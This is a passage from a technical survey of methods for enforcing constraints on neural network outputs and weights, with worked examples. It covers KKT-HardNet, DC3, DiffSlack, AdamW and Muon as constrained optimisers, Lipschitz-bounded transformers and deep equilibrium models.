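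In the first example, a network learns two functions of one input, y₁ = 8x³ + 5 and y₂ = 2x − 1, subject to an equation that links them. The other two problems in the table are separating a refrigerant mixture by distillation and blending streams with different sulphur contents. The table gives the average violation and the mean squared error on validation data. The penalised network has a fixed penalty on constraint violation, not on the KKT conditions, so these results do not directly compare the two uses of KKT conditions.

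| Problem | Measure | Plain network | Penalised network | KKT-HardNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example (2 outputs, 1 constraint) | Violation | 9.1 | 0.12 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| | Error | 124 | 607 | 76 |
| Distillation (9 outputs, 6 constraints) | Violation | 0.24 | 0.025 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| | Error | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.087 | 0.11 |
| Blending (5 outputs, 6 constraints) | Violation | 551 | 29 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
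| | Error | 68 | 71 | 92 |

The layer nearly eliminated the violations, but the predictions were not always accurate. In the first example, the target for y₁ ranges only from 13 to 69, so a mean squared error of 76 is a poor fit. The targets satisfy the constraint exactly, so a plain network that had learned them well would also have violated it only slightly.

In the distillation problem, the plain network matched the data almost perfectly and still violated the constraints by 0.24 on average. The data must therefore violate the equations by about that much. Iftakher and colleagues report that four of the six equations hold in the data to about 10⁻⁹, so the mismatch must come from the other two, the balances for the two refrigerants. Enforcing those balances moved the predictions away from the data. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 also did so, cutting the violation from 0.2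 to 0.003 but increasing the error from 0.002 to 0.11, about the same error as with the layer. When Iftakher and colleagues enforced only the four equations that the data satisfy, the layer's error was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, slightly lower than the plain network's 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

These problems are small, with at most nine outputs and six constraints. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) point out in *DiffSlack* that every inequality adds a slack variable, a multiplier and further equations, so the system could become too large when a problem has many inequalities.

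The solver can also fail. KKT-HardNet takes a fixed number of steps, 30 in the first example and 100 in the blending problem, and returns the last point even if it is infeasible. If the linear system in a step has no unique solution, the layer solves a slightly modified system that always has one, but the resulting step may not lead to a feasible point. Iftakher and colleagues do not prove that the steps converge. They suggest training the network without the layer at first, so that the solver starts from better proposals.

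### Repeated linearisation

The circle shows when this kind of solver works. Let c(y) = y₁² + y₂² − 1, so that the constraint is c(y) = 0. Near the current point, the constraint is approximately linear, with gradient ∇c(y) = (2y₁, 2y₂). Projecting onto the linear approximation gives the step

y ← y − c(y)∇c(y)/‖∇c(y)‖².

At (1.5, 0), c is 1.25 and the gradient is (3, 0), so the first coordinate falls by 1.25/3 to 1.0833. The next two steps take it to 1.0032 and 1.000005. Once the point is close to the circle, the error after each step is about half the square of the previous error.

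At the centre, (0, 0), the gradient is zero, so the linear approximation gives no direction to move in and the step is undefined. Close to the centre, the step is very large. From (0.01, 0), the first step lands at about (50, 0), and it takes eight more steps to reduce the violation to about 0.0001.

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the HardNet layer of the previous section to nonlinear constraints with a damped version of this step,

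y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

Here J is the matrix of constraint gradients, r is the vector of violations and ε is a positive number. With ε = 0 and linear constraints, this is the original HardNet formula.

Damping makes the step well defined everywhere. The undamped step is computed to keep every satisfied inequality constraint at its current value, so the point can only move parallel to that constraint's boundary. If the boundaries are curved, this can stop the point from ever reaching the feasible set. Damping fixes this by letting the values of satisfied constraints change a little. It does not help at the centre of the circle, where J is zero, because the damped step is also zero and the point stays at (0, 0) with a violation of 1.

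Let V be half the sum of the squared violations. Goertzen and colleagues prove that V shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, provided that a feasible point exists and that three conditions hold:

1. V is L-smooth, and ε is greater than L/2.
2. V satisfies the PL condition from the first section, so its squared gradient is at least 2μV for some μ > 0.
3. The constraint functions are Lipschitz.

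The PL condition replaces convexity. It holds if the gradients of the violated constraints and the equalities stay linearly independent by a margin that does not shrink to zero. For the circle, the squared gradient of V is 8‖y‖²V, so the condition holds with μ = 1 at any point at least ½ from the centre and fails at the centre. The proof requires the conditions only along the path of the steps, so it covers the run from (1.5, 0).

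However, the guarantee requires a lot of damping. Within 1.5 of the centre, L is 11.5, so ε must exceed 5.75. With ε = 6, each step near the circle multiplies the error by about 0.6. With ε = 0.3, which Goertzen and colleagues used in an experiment on a different problem, the factor would be 0.07, but the theorem would not apply.

*FSNet* (Nguyen and Donti, 2025) also relies on the PL condition. In the analysis, the correction is gradient descent on the sum of squared violations, starting from the network's prediction. If that sum is smooth and satisfies the PL condition, and a feasible point exists, the violation falls geometrically. For the circle, the gradient again vanishes at the centre, so a prediction there would never move.

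FSNet's training loss is the objective at the corrected point plus a penalty on the distance between prediction and correction. Under further boundedness and smoothness assumptions, Nguyen and Donti prove that training comes close to a stationary point in the weights, even if the correction stops after a finite number of steps. On their convex test problems, the corrected answers had objective values less than 0.2% above the optimum. On some non-convex problems, FSNet found better local solutions than a conventional solver.

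### DC3 and later comparisons

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021), in *DC3*, introduced an influential early method for nonlinear constraints. It treats equalities and inequalities separately:

1. The network predicts only some of the variables.
2. A completion step solves the equality constraints for the rest, using Newton's method if there is no formula.
3. A correction step reduces the inequality violations by gradient descent on the predicted variables, while the other variables change so as to keep the equalities satisfied.

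Completion requires the equations to have a solution for whatever the network predicts. On the unit circle, y₁ = 0.6 can be completed with y₂ = 0.8 or −0.8, but y₁ = 1.2 has no matching y₂. Training also needs the derivative of the completed variables with respect to the predicted ones, here −y₁/y₂, which does not exist at y₂ = 0.

The correction step provably converges if the constraints are linear. For nonlinear constraints, Donti and colleagues argue only that gradient descent works well in practice when it starts close to a feasible point. The training loss penalises constraint violations to bring the network's predictions that close.

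Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on the AC version of optimal power flow, which uses the grid's nonlinear equations, for a grid with 57 nodes. The average cost was 3.82, compared with 3.81 for a conventional solver that took about ten times as long. Average constraint violations rounded to zero at two decimal places. But in 3 of the 100 test cases, DC3's cost was below the optimum, by as much as 5.5%, which they attribute to slight violations. In the other 97 cases, the average excess cost was 0.22%.

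Later papers rate DC3 less highly. As the previous section described, Grontas and colleagues found its constraint violations too large on problems with 1,000 variables. Goertzen and colleagues compared it with HardNet++ on a control problem in which a wheeled robot must reach a target without entering an elliptical obstacle. The network plans ten time steps at once, which gives 50 variables. Thirty equalities describe how the robot moves, and 50 inequalities limit its controls and keep it out of the obstacle. The table gives results for 100 starting positions, with excess cost measured against a conventional solver.

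| Measure | HardNet++ | DC3 | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 14% | 25% |
| Largest excess cost | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest violation, equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Largest violation, control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.11 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced plans with much lower objective values and smaller inequality violations, while DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, because its completion step solves them. Even after 500 correction steps, some HardNet++ plans violated those equations by up to 0.058, so the robot could not follow them precisely. Goertzen and colleagues do not report L or μ for this problem, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers the experiment. The PL condition cannot hold everywhere, because the gradient of the obstacle constraint is zero at the obstacle's centre.

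### DiffSlack

Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach on a much larger set of constraints. Their network, DiffSlack, plans a path of 40 points for a car. Each path must satisfy 200 inequalities, of which 120 prevent collisions, 40 limit how sharply the car turns and 40 limit the spacing between points.

DiffSlack rewrites each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 as g(y) + s² = 0 and corrects y and s together by repeated linearisation. The network predicts the starting values of s. If the network's proposed y already satisfies a constraint and s is predicted well, s² equals −g(y), so the equation holds and needs no correction. Unlike KKT-HardNet, DiffSlack does not need multipliers as extra unknowns.

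The theory replaces convexity with two local conditions. The gradients of the equations must stay linearly independent near the feasible set, by a fixed margin. The network's prediction must also lie in what Wang and colleagues call a reach tube, a region around the feasible set narrow enough that every point in it has a unique nearest feasible point. For the circle, the tube contains every point less than 1 away from it, which excludes the centre.

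Slack variables help with the first condition because each one lets its equation change separately. They do not help at the centre of an obstacle. Suppose a point has to stay outside the unit disc, so that 1 − y₁² − y₂² + s² = 0. Steps that start from y = (0, 0) change only s, but 1 + s² = 0 has no real solution.

The network first trains with penalties but without the correction layer, to move its predictions closer to the feasible set, and then trains with the layer. Skipping the first stage lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 89.7% and raised the average distance between the end of the path and the goal from 0.35 m to 2.64 m.

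The table gives results for 20,000 simulated scenes with eight obstacles each. ENFORCE is another layer based on repeated linearisation. It handles inequalities with the same square-root equation as KKT-HardNet. The first two methods are conventional planners and ran on a CPU, while the networks ran on a GPU.

| Method | Collision-free paths | Time per path |
|---|---|---|
| Search (Hybrid A*) | 98.8% | 12.3 s |
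| Conventional optimisation | 82.4% | 1.5 s |
| DiffSlack | 93.8% | 0.098 s |
| ENFORCE | 84.1% | 0.110 s |
| DC3, 50 correction steps | 82.8% | 0.101 s |
| DC3, 100 correction steps | 86.4% | 0.203 s |
| Network with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 0.0002 s |

DiffSlack was the most reliable of the networks, and much more reliable than the fixed penalty. About 1,240 of its paths still collided with an obstacle, even though Wang and colleagues had generated every scene to have a feasible path.

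The reported failures are of two kinds. Sometimes the predicted path clips an obstacle, and moving it clear bends the path too sharply or spreads the points too far apart. The solver then reaches its limit of 50 steps before it can repair the new violations. In other cases, the network predicts a route through a cluster of obstacles where no gap is wide enough. The feasible route goes around the cluster, but small corrections cannot move the path from one side of an obstacle to the other. More steps might fix the first kind of failure but not the second.

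The evidence against DC3 is fairly consistent, though all of it comes from researchers proposing rival methods. DC3's results also depend on the computing budget, since doubling the number of correction steps raised its success rate by nearly four percentage points.

### Homeomorphic projection

Liang, Chen and Low proposed a different approach in 2024, called homeomorphic projection. It requires the feasible set to be homeomorphic to a ball, which means that one can deform the set into a ball continuously, without tearing it or gluing parts together. Schneider and Kuhn describe the method, which works as follows:

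1. Train an invertible network to map a unit ball onto the feasible set, with as little distortion as possible.
2. If a prediction is infeasible, use the inverse map to find the corresponding point in the ball's coordinates.
3. Search by bisection along the line from that point to the ball's centre. At each step, map the midpoint back and check whether it is feasible.

If the ball's centre maps to a feasible point, the search always has a feasible point to return, even if the map is imperfect. Ten halvings narrow the search to about a thousandth of the original line. However, with a distorted map, the search can return a point far from the prediction, which may be a poor solution.

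A star-shaped region meets the condition even when it is not convex, but a region with a hole, such as a ring, or one in two separate pieces does not. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) includes test sets called "Concentric Circles" and "Two Moons", and such shapes are common in engineering. For example, the safe positions around an obstacle form a region with a hole.

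Liang and Chen relaxed the condition in 2025 with a method called bisection projection. A second network predicts a point inside the feasible set, and the method searches along the straight line from that point to the first network's infeasible prediction. According to Wang and colleagues, the method works for general closed and bounded sets. However, if the second network's point is itself infeasible, the search may have no feasible point to return.

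### The worst case of a trained network

One can also leave the network unchanged and compute its largest constraint violation over an entire range of inputs. Andreas Venzke, Guannan Qu, Steven Low and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis did this in 2020 for networks that predict solutions to DC optimal power flow.

For a fixed activation pattern (which neurons are on and which are off), a ReLU network's output is linear in its input, and finding the largest violation is a linear program. The method uses mixed-integer optimisation to search over these patterns. It represents each neuron's state by a variable that is 0 or 1, and discards whole groups of patterns that provably do not contain the maximum.

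Suppose a network outputs 10·max(0, x − 0.9) for an input x between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 0.5. When the neuron is off, the output is 0, so there is no violation. When it is on, the violation is 10(x − 0.9) − 0.5 wherever that is positive, and it is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5. The average violation over all inputs is 0.0125, a fortieth of the worst case.

Venzke and co-authors applied the method to grids with up to 300 nodes. The true worst-case violation was up to about ten times the largest one they found by sampling inputs. It occurred at the edges of the input range, and training on a wider range than the one they checked made it smaller. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis did the same kind of calculation for their networks trained with KKT conditions in the loss. Worst-case violations were smaller than for ordinary networks, although the KKT penalty did not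 guarantee feasibility by itself.

Unlike a statistical test on held-out data, this calculation covers every input in the chosen range. It does not require convexity, because the search covers all the linear pieces of the network. The main obstacle is the number of pieces, since a network with 150 hidden neurons has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of states. The solver can usually discard most of them, but the time can still grow exponentially with network size. The exact calculation also relies on the DC approximation, which is linear. In the AC equations, the violation is a nonlinear function of the predicted voltages, so a mixed-integer linear program can only bound or approximate it.

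## Limits on the size of the weights

The last two sections covered constraints on a network's outputs. Constraints on the weights are easier to satisfy because the optimiser sets the weights directly. Developers cap the size of the weights to keep training stable, and sometimes to limit how much a small change in the input can change the output.

### Projection and Frank-Wolfe steps

Suppose the weights of the two-weight network from the first section, with loss (ab − 1)²/2, must satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1. Projected gradient descent divides the weight vector by its length whenever a gradient step makes it longer than 1. The weights then satisfy the cap after every step, however irregular the loss is, because only the allowed set (here a disc) has to be convex.

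The cap also makes the loss L-smooth, because the curvature inside the disc never exceeds 2.5 in absolute value. A run from (10, 10) with a step size of 0.1, which diverged without the cap, still goes to (−89, −89) on its first gradient step, but projection then brings the weights back to about (−0.71, −0.71). This is one of the two best permitted points, with a loss of 1/8. The loss is still not convex inside the disc, and the run from (0.5, −0.5) still ends at the origin.

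At a constrained minimum the gradient may not be zero, so convergence proofs need another measure of progress. Wu and colleagues use the gradient mapping, the movement produced by one projected step divided by the step size. At (0.71, 0.71) the gradient has length 0.5, but projection undoes the step, so the gradient mapping is zero. For general models, Wu and colleagues guarantee only stationarity, and reaching a tolerance of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε².

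Projection can be slow for large weight matrices. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Projecting onto a spectral-norm limit means reducing any larger singular values to that limit, so the optimiser would have to compute each matrix's singular values after every step.

The Frank-Wolfe method, from 1956, needs no projection. Each step does the following:

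1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights x.
2. Find the point y of the allowed set where g·y is lowest.
3. Replace x with (1 − γ)x + γy, for a step size γ between 0 and 1.

The new point lies on the segment between two allowed points, so it is allowed if the set is convex. This again holds for a loss of any shape. When the set limits each weight to between −r and r, every entry of y is r or −r, with the opposite sign to the corresponding entry of the gradient. When the set limits a matrix's spectral norm to r, y is −rUVᵀ, where g = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the gradient. This y has the same singular vectors as the negative gradient, with every non-zero singular value set to r.

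Suppose each weight in the two-weight network may be at most 1 in size and the current weights are (0.5, 0.2). The gradient is (−0.18, −0.45), so y is (1, 1), and a step with γ = 0.1 gives (0.55, 0.28). The Frank-Wolfe gap, g·(x − y), is 0.45 here. The gap is zero exactly when x satisfies the first-order condition. *LionMuon* (2026), which alternates between two optimisers, uses the gap to measure convergence. However, the gap is also zero at the origin, so a small gap does not guarantee a low loss.

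### Weight decay as a constraint

Some common optimisers take Frank-Wolfe steps without anyone having written down a constraint. Developers often use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, separately from the optimiser's update Δ:

x ← (1 − ηλ)x − ηΔ,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. In plain gradient descent, Δ is the gradient, which can have any length, and weight decay acts as the penalty described in the section on KKT points. The effect is different if the optimiser always keeps ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1. By the triangle inequality, the new weights then have norm at most (1 − ηλ)‖x‖ + η, so

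‖new x‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖x‖ − 1/λ).

If ηλ is at most 1, a weight norm that starts below 1/λ never exceeds it, and any excess over 1/λ shrinks geometrically. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, weights that start with norm 20 exceed the limit of 10 by less than 0.07 after 5,000 steps. This holds for any loss and any direction of Δ.

Suppose Δ is also the unit step along which the loss rises fastest. Then −Δ/λ is the Frank-Wolfe target y for the ball of radius 1/λ, and the update becomes x ← (1 − γ)x + γy with γ = ηλ. Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that this update and Frank-Wolfe produce identical steps once the weights are inside the ball.

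### AdamW and the largest weight

AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay. For each weight, it keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and its update is m/√v. When the gradient is steady, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so AdamW behaves like the Frank-Wolfe method with a limit of 1/λ on the size of each weight, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

Xie and Li proved that if AdamW's weights converge, they converge to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss subject to no weight exceeding 1/λ in size. If the loss is convex, that point minimises the loss under this constraint. Both results require a continuously differentiable loss, gradients computed on the whole training set, and learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum. The averaging rates β₁ (for m) and β₂ (for v) must also satisfy β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1.

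The theorem assumes that the weights converge and does not prove it. Xie and Li note that this is hard to prove in general, and that the Frank-Wolfe method's iterates may fail to converge even for a convex loss.

The limit on the weights is also less strict than in the Frank-Wolfe method, because a single AdamW update can be larger than 1. Suppose the rates are the defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, and a weight's gradient has been near zero for a long time and then jumps to g. The averages become m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², and the update is about 3.2 in size. If the two rates are equal, m² cannot exceed v, so no update is larger than 1.

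Xie and Li tested the limit on the largest weight in a small two-layer transformer, using limits of 1 and 0.5. Both limits held approximately when β₁ and β₂ were equal, and also when they were 0.9 and 0.95. With the default values, the largest weight exceeded both limits. The defaults satisfy the theorem's condition that β₁ ≤ β₂, but the theorem covers only where the weights end up if they converge. Xie and Li's bound for weights during training requires ηλ to be much smaller than 1 − β₂, and with the defaults it was several times larger.

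Ordinary training computes gradients from small batches, so they are noisy. Xie and Li expect the weights to stay well below 1/λ when the noise is large, because noise increases v but not the average of m. If a weight's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the average update is only about 0.1, and weight decay balances it when the weight reaches about a tenth of the limit. With this much noise, the constrained problem poorly describes what training solves.

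### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon averages the gradients of a weight matrix and then sets all the non-zero singular values of the average to 1. Its update therefore has a spectral norm of at most 1, and weight decay with coefficient λ limits the spectral norm of the weights to 1/λ. In practice, Muon uses a polynomial that brings the singular values only approximately to 1. If the update's spectral norm can be as large as b, the limit becomes b/λ.

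Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove more about the loss than Xie and Li do for AdamW. They use the score

S(X) = ‖∇F(X)‖_tr + λ⟨X, ∇F(X)⟩,

where F is the loss, ‖·‖_tr is the sum of the singular values and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score is λ times the Frank-Wolfe gap, and a feasible X is a KKT point exactly when S(X) = 0. For a single weight x with gradient g, the score is |g| + λxg. It is zero if g is zero, or if the weight is at its limit and the loss is still pushing it outwards.

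Suppose the loss is L-smooth and attains its minimum, the weights start within the limit, and Muon's two momentum rates satisfy 0 < β₁ < β₂ < 1. With exact gradients and a constant step size proportional to 1/√T, the smallest score over T steps is at most a constant times 1/√T. With noisy gradients, the bound has an extra term proportional to σ/√n, where σ measures the noise and n is the batch size. More steps do not remove this term, and halving it requires batches four times as large. These results do not assume convergence, but they bound the score only at the best step, which may not be the last.

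Chen and colleagues also claim that the weights themselves converge to a KKT point as the noise goes to zero, if the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. They infer convergence from the steps shrinking to zero, which is not enough. A point that moves around a circle in steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions, but it never converges because the total distance it travels is infinite. A later KKT result for the same family of optimisers, in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), again assumes that the weights converge.

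The smoothness assumption also matters. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) constructs convex functions with kinks on which Muon without weight decay fails to converge to a minimum, for any non-increasing step sizes chosen in advance. Networks with ReLU activations also have kinks.

Chen and colleagues checked the limit on image classifiers and on language models with up to 300 million weights. In one image classifier, singular values that started above the limit fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The singular values in the larger models also stayed within the limit. The triangle inequality already guarantees this, so the checks confirm that the implementation keeps the singular values within the limit but do not test whether training reaches a KKT point.

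Pethick, Xie and colleagues (*Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, 2025) make the constraint explicit. The developer chooses a norm for each layer and a radius, and the optimiser takes Frank-Wolfe steps with averaged gradients. Weights that start inside the norm ball of that radius stay inside it. For a smooth non-convex loss with noisy gradients, they prove convergence to stationarity at a rate of n^(−1/4) after n steps, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. Their algorithm returns an iterate chosen at random from the whole run, so this result does not cover the last iterate either.

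A cap can also exclude the best weights. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proves this for Muon with the convex loss ½‖W − A‖², whose minimum is at W = A. With λ = 0.1, the spectral norm of W ends up no greater than 10. If A is a diagonal matrix with entries 15 and 1, the best permitted W has entries 10 and 1, and its loss is 12.5 instead of 0.

### From weight norms to a Lipschitz constant

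A cap on the weights limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, and ReLU has a constant of 1. A plain ReLU network therefore has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the product of its layers' spectral norms. For ten layers with norm 2, this bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

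Such a bound can certify that small changes to an input will not alter a prediction. If the sign of the output decides the class and the output is 5, a network with a constant of 1,024 cannot change its prediction unless the input moves by at least 5/1,024, or about 0.005. This distance depends only on the ratio of the output to the constant, so dividing the output by 1,024 reduces the constant to 1 without making the network more robust. Similarly, rescaling the weights left the normalised margin unchanged in the section on KKT points.

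Weight decay's limits are usually too loose to be useful here. With λ = 0.1, Muon limits each layer's norm to 10, and multiplying these limits over ten layers gives a bound of 10¹⁰. AdamW's limit on individual weights is weaker still. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds each layer's constant by BN when no weight is larger than B and layers have at most N neurons, measuring distance by the largest change in any entry. For ten layers with B = 1 and N = 1,000, the product of these bounds is 10³⁰.

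The product of the layers' norms can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant because different layers can stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has norm 2, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.2. For five such pairs, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is 0.00032. Computing the exact constant of a large network is generally intractable.

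Many modern networks include normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Xie and Li point out that only the direction of the weights before such a layer matters, so a cap on their size does not restrict what the network can compute. Skip connections raise the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives x + h(x) a constant of 1 + L when h has constant L. With L = 1, the bound therefore doubles at every layer and reaches about 17 million after 24 layers.

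*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. Suppose three tokens have the values x, R and −R and all the learned weights are 1. Near x = 0, the output for the first token changes at (1 + 2R²)/3 times the rate of x, which is 67 times for R = 10 and about 6,700 times for R = 100. Capping the weights therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant only if the activations are bounded too.

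### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture to deal with these problems. They removed the normalisation layers, capped the size of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and scaled down the attention scores. In a network with N layers, they replaced each skip connection with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)h(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if h does. They also capped the norm of each weight matrix after every training step.

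One of their methods, the spectral soft cap, uses a polynomial to reduce large singular values while barely changing small ones. They prove that it keeps the weights' spectral norm within the cap when the optimiser is Muon. The proof relies on the known limit on the size of Muon's updates, since the polynomial only has to undo the most that one update can add to the norm. AdamW's updates have no such limit on their spectral norm, so the proof does not cover AdamW.

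Small networks performed well with low Lipschitz bounds. A transformer with two million weights and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on held-out Shakespeare text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that Newhouse and colleagues say may not be carefully tuned. Of two image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45%, the one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under adversarial attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. The classifiers used different optimisers and weight constraints, so the lower bound may not be the only cause.

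The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million weights trained on internet text. The table gives accuracy on held-out text.

| Cap on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 8, normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
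| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data. The bound grows so quickly partly because two consecutive matrices, each capped at 8, can stretch a vector by a factor of 64. It also grows because attention becomes more sensitive as the activations get larger, and they can grow from layer to layer.

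The caps still stabilised training, and the modified architecture diverged without them. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues infer from this that the bound is loose. It probably is, but small activations do not prove low sensitivity. For example, the function sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000.

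Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 constrains a language model's answers very little. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by root-mean-square size and cap embeddings at 1, so replacing one word can move the input by up to 2 and the output by up to 20. The output contains a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and a root-mean-square change of 20 could change a single score by more than 4,000. The bound is more informative for images or sensor readings, where small changes in the input are common. A bound below 1 also guarantees a fixed point for a network that feeds its output back in as input.

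The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 and the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ both kept their weights within their caps, but only the bound of 10 could support a guarantee about outputs. Even that guarantee would only limit how much the output changes when the input changes. It would not show that the outputs are safe, because a network that gives the same unsafe answer to every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

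Showing that a network's outputs stay within a limit requires both its Lipschitz constant and tests. If the output at a tested input is 0.5 below the limit and the Lipschitz constant is 10, the limit also holds at every input within 0.05. For a network with one input variable between 0 and 1, ten such tests can cover the whole range. With ten such variables, covering every combination takes at least four trillion tests. With a constant of 10²⁶⁴, even a single variable would need about 10²⁶⁴ tests.

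## Contraction in networks defined by a fixed point

Contraction matters most in a network that feeds its output back in as input. In a deep equilibrium network, the output z for an input x is a solution of z = f(z, x), where f is a trained layer. Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced this design in 2019. They had observed that when a network reuses the same weights in every layer, its activations converge as the number of layers grows, so they solved for the limit directly. The result behaves like a network with infinitely many layers, but training needs to store only the solution, not the activations of every layer.

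### One solution, several or none

Suppose a network's output is a value of z that satisfies z = f(z, x), where f(z, x) = tanh(wz + x) and z, w and x are single numbers. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so f multiplies the distance between two values of z by at most |w|. With w = 0.5, f is a contraction in z, and by Banach's theorem the network has exactly one output for each input, whatever value the solver starts from.

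With w = 2 and x = 0, there are three solutions, at 0 and about ±0.96. The slope of f is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at the other two, so applying f repeatedly moves z away from 0 and towards 0.96 or −0.96. If the solver always starts from z = 0, an input of 0.01 gives an output near 0.96, and an input of −0.01 gives one near −0.96.

Repeated application can fail to converge even when there is only one solution. With w = −2 and x = 0, the only solution is 0, but from any other starting value the sequence ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96. Some layers have no solution. With ReLU in place of tanh, w = 2 and x = 1, the equation is z = max(0, 2z + 1), and repeated application makes z grow without bound.

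### What the 2019 models left open

The original design does not restrict the weights, so a solution may not exist or be unique, and the solver may not find one. Bai and co-authors used Broyden's method, an approximate version of Newton's method. It can find solutions that repeatedly applying the layer would move away from, but it may also fail. Sato and Iiduka (2026) report in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* that the resulting models are 2.5 to 3 times slower than ordinary networks.

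Training can make the solver slower still. With w = 0.5, ten steps reduce the error about a thousandfold. If training raises w to 0.99, the same reduction takes about 690 steps near the solution for x = 0. *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) notes that the number of solver iterations rises during training in standard deep equilibrium models.

The gradients can also become unstable. Differentiating both sides of z = tanh(wz + x) gives

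dz/dx = s/(1 − ws), where s = 1 − z² is the slope of tanh at the solution.

This formula uses only the solution, so training takes little memory. With w = 0.99 and x = 0, however, it equals 100, so any gradient passed back through the layer grows a hundredfold. The formula is also valid only at a solution. Jeon, Lee and Choi (2020), in *Differentiable Forward and Backward Fixed-Point Iteration Layers*, warn that training can be unstable if the solver stops before it converges. Their layers assume a Lipschitz constant below 1.

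In a larger network, the matrix I − J replaces 1 − ws, where J holds the derivatives of f with respect to z. Inverting this matrix takes a lot of computation, so training usually gets the gradient by solving a second fixed-point problem, which is linear. The Lipschitz constant of the linear problem's map is the norm of J at the solution, which cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant of f. If f is a contraction, each problem therefore has a unique solution, which can be found by applying its map repeatedly.

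### Monotone operator models

In 2020, Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter proposed a condition that permits weights of much larger magnitude than a contraction does. For the tanh example, it requires w to be at most 1 − m for some fixed m > 0. The function z − tanh(wz + x) then always increases with z, so it crosses zero exactly once. This covers w = −2, where repeated application fails to converge. Averaging each new value with the old one restores convergence, because the map ½z + ½tanh(−2z) is a contraction with constant 0.5.

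For a weight matrix W, they write

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B instead of W. Every choice of A and B satisfies the condition, so there is nothing to check after training. The solver uses splitting algorithms, which provably converge with a suitable step size.

The solver can be slow even when the guarantee holds. With w = −20 there is still only one solution, but even the best weighted average of old and new values has a contraction constant of 0.91, so each step is guaranteed to remove only 9% of the error. Gabor and colleagues report that monotone operator models also need more iterations as training proceeds. They add that these models compute convolutions (the standard operation for images) with Fourier transforms, which makes the convolutions two to three times slower.

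### Positive concave maps

Gabor and colleagues replace the monotone condition with three simpler ones: the weights in W must be non-negative, the activation function must be concave and increasing on non-negative numbers, and f(0, x) must be positive in every entry. They also use activations that level off or grow slowly enough to ensure a solution exists, such as tanh, the sigmoid or a ReLU capped at 6.

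A short argument shows why there cannot be two solutions. Write g(z) for f(z, x). Concavity and g(0) > 0 imply that g(λz) < λg(z) for every λ > 1. Suppose that u and v are both solutions, and let λ be the smallest number for which u ≤ λv in every entry. If λ were above 1, then

u = g(u) ≤ g(λv) < λg(v) = λv,

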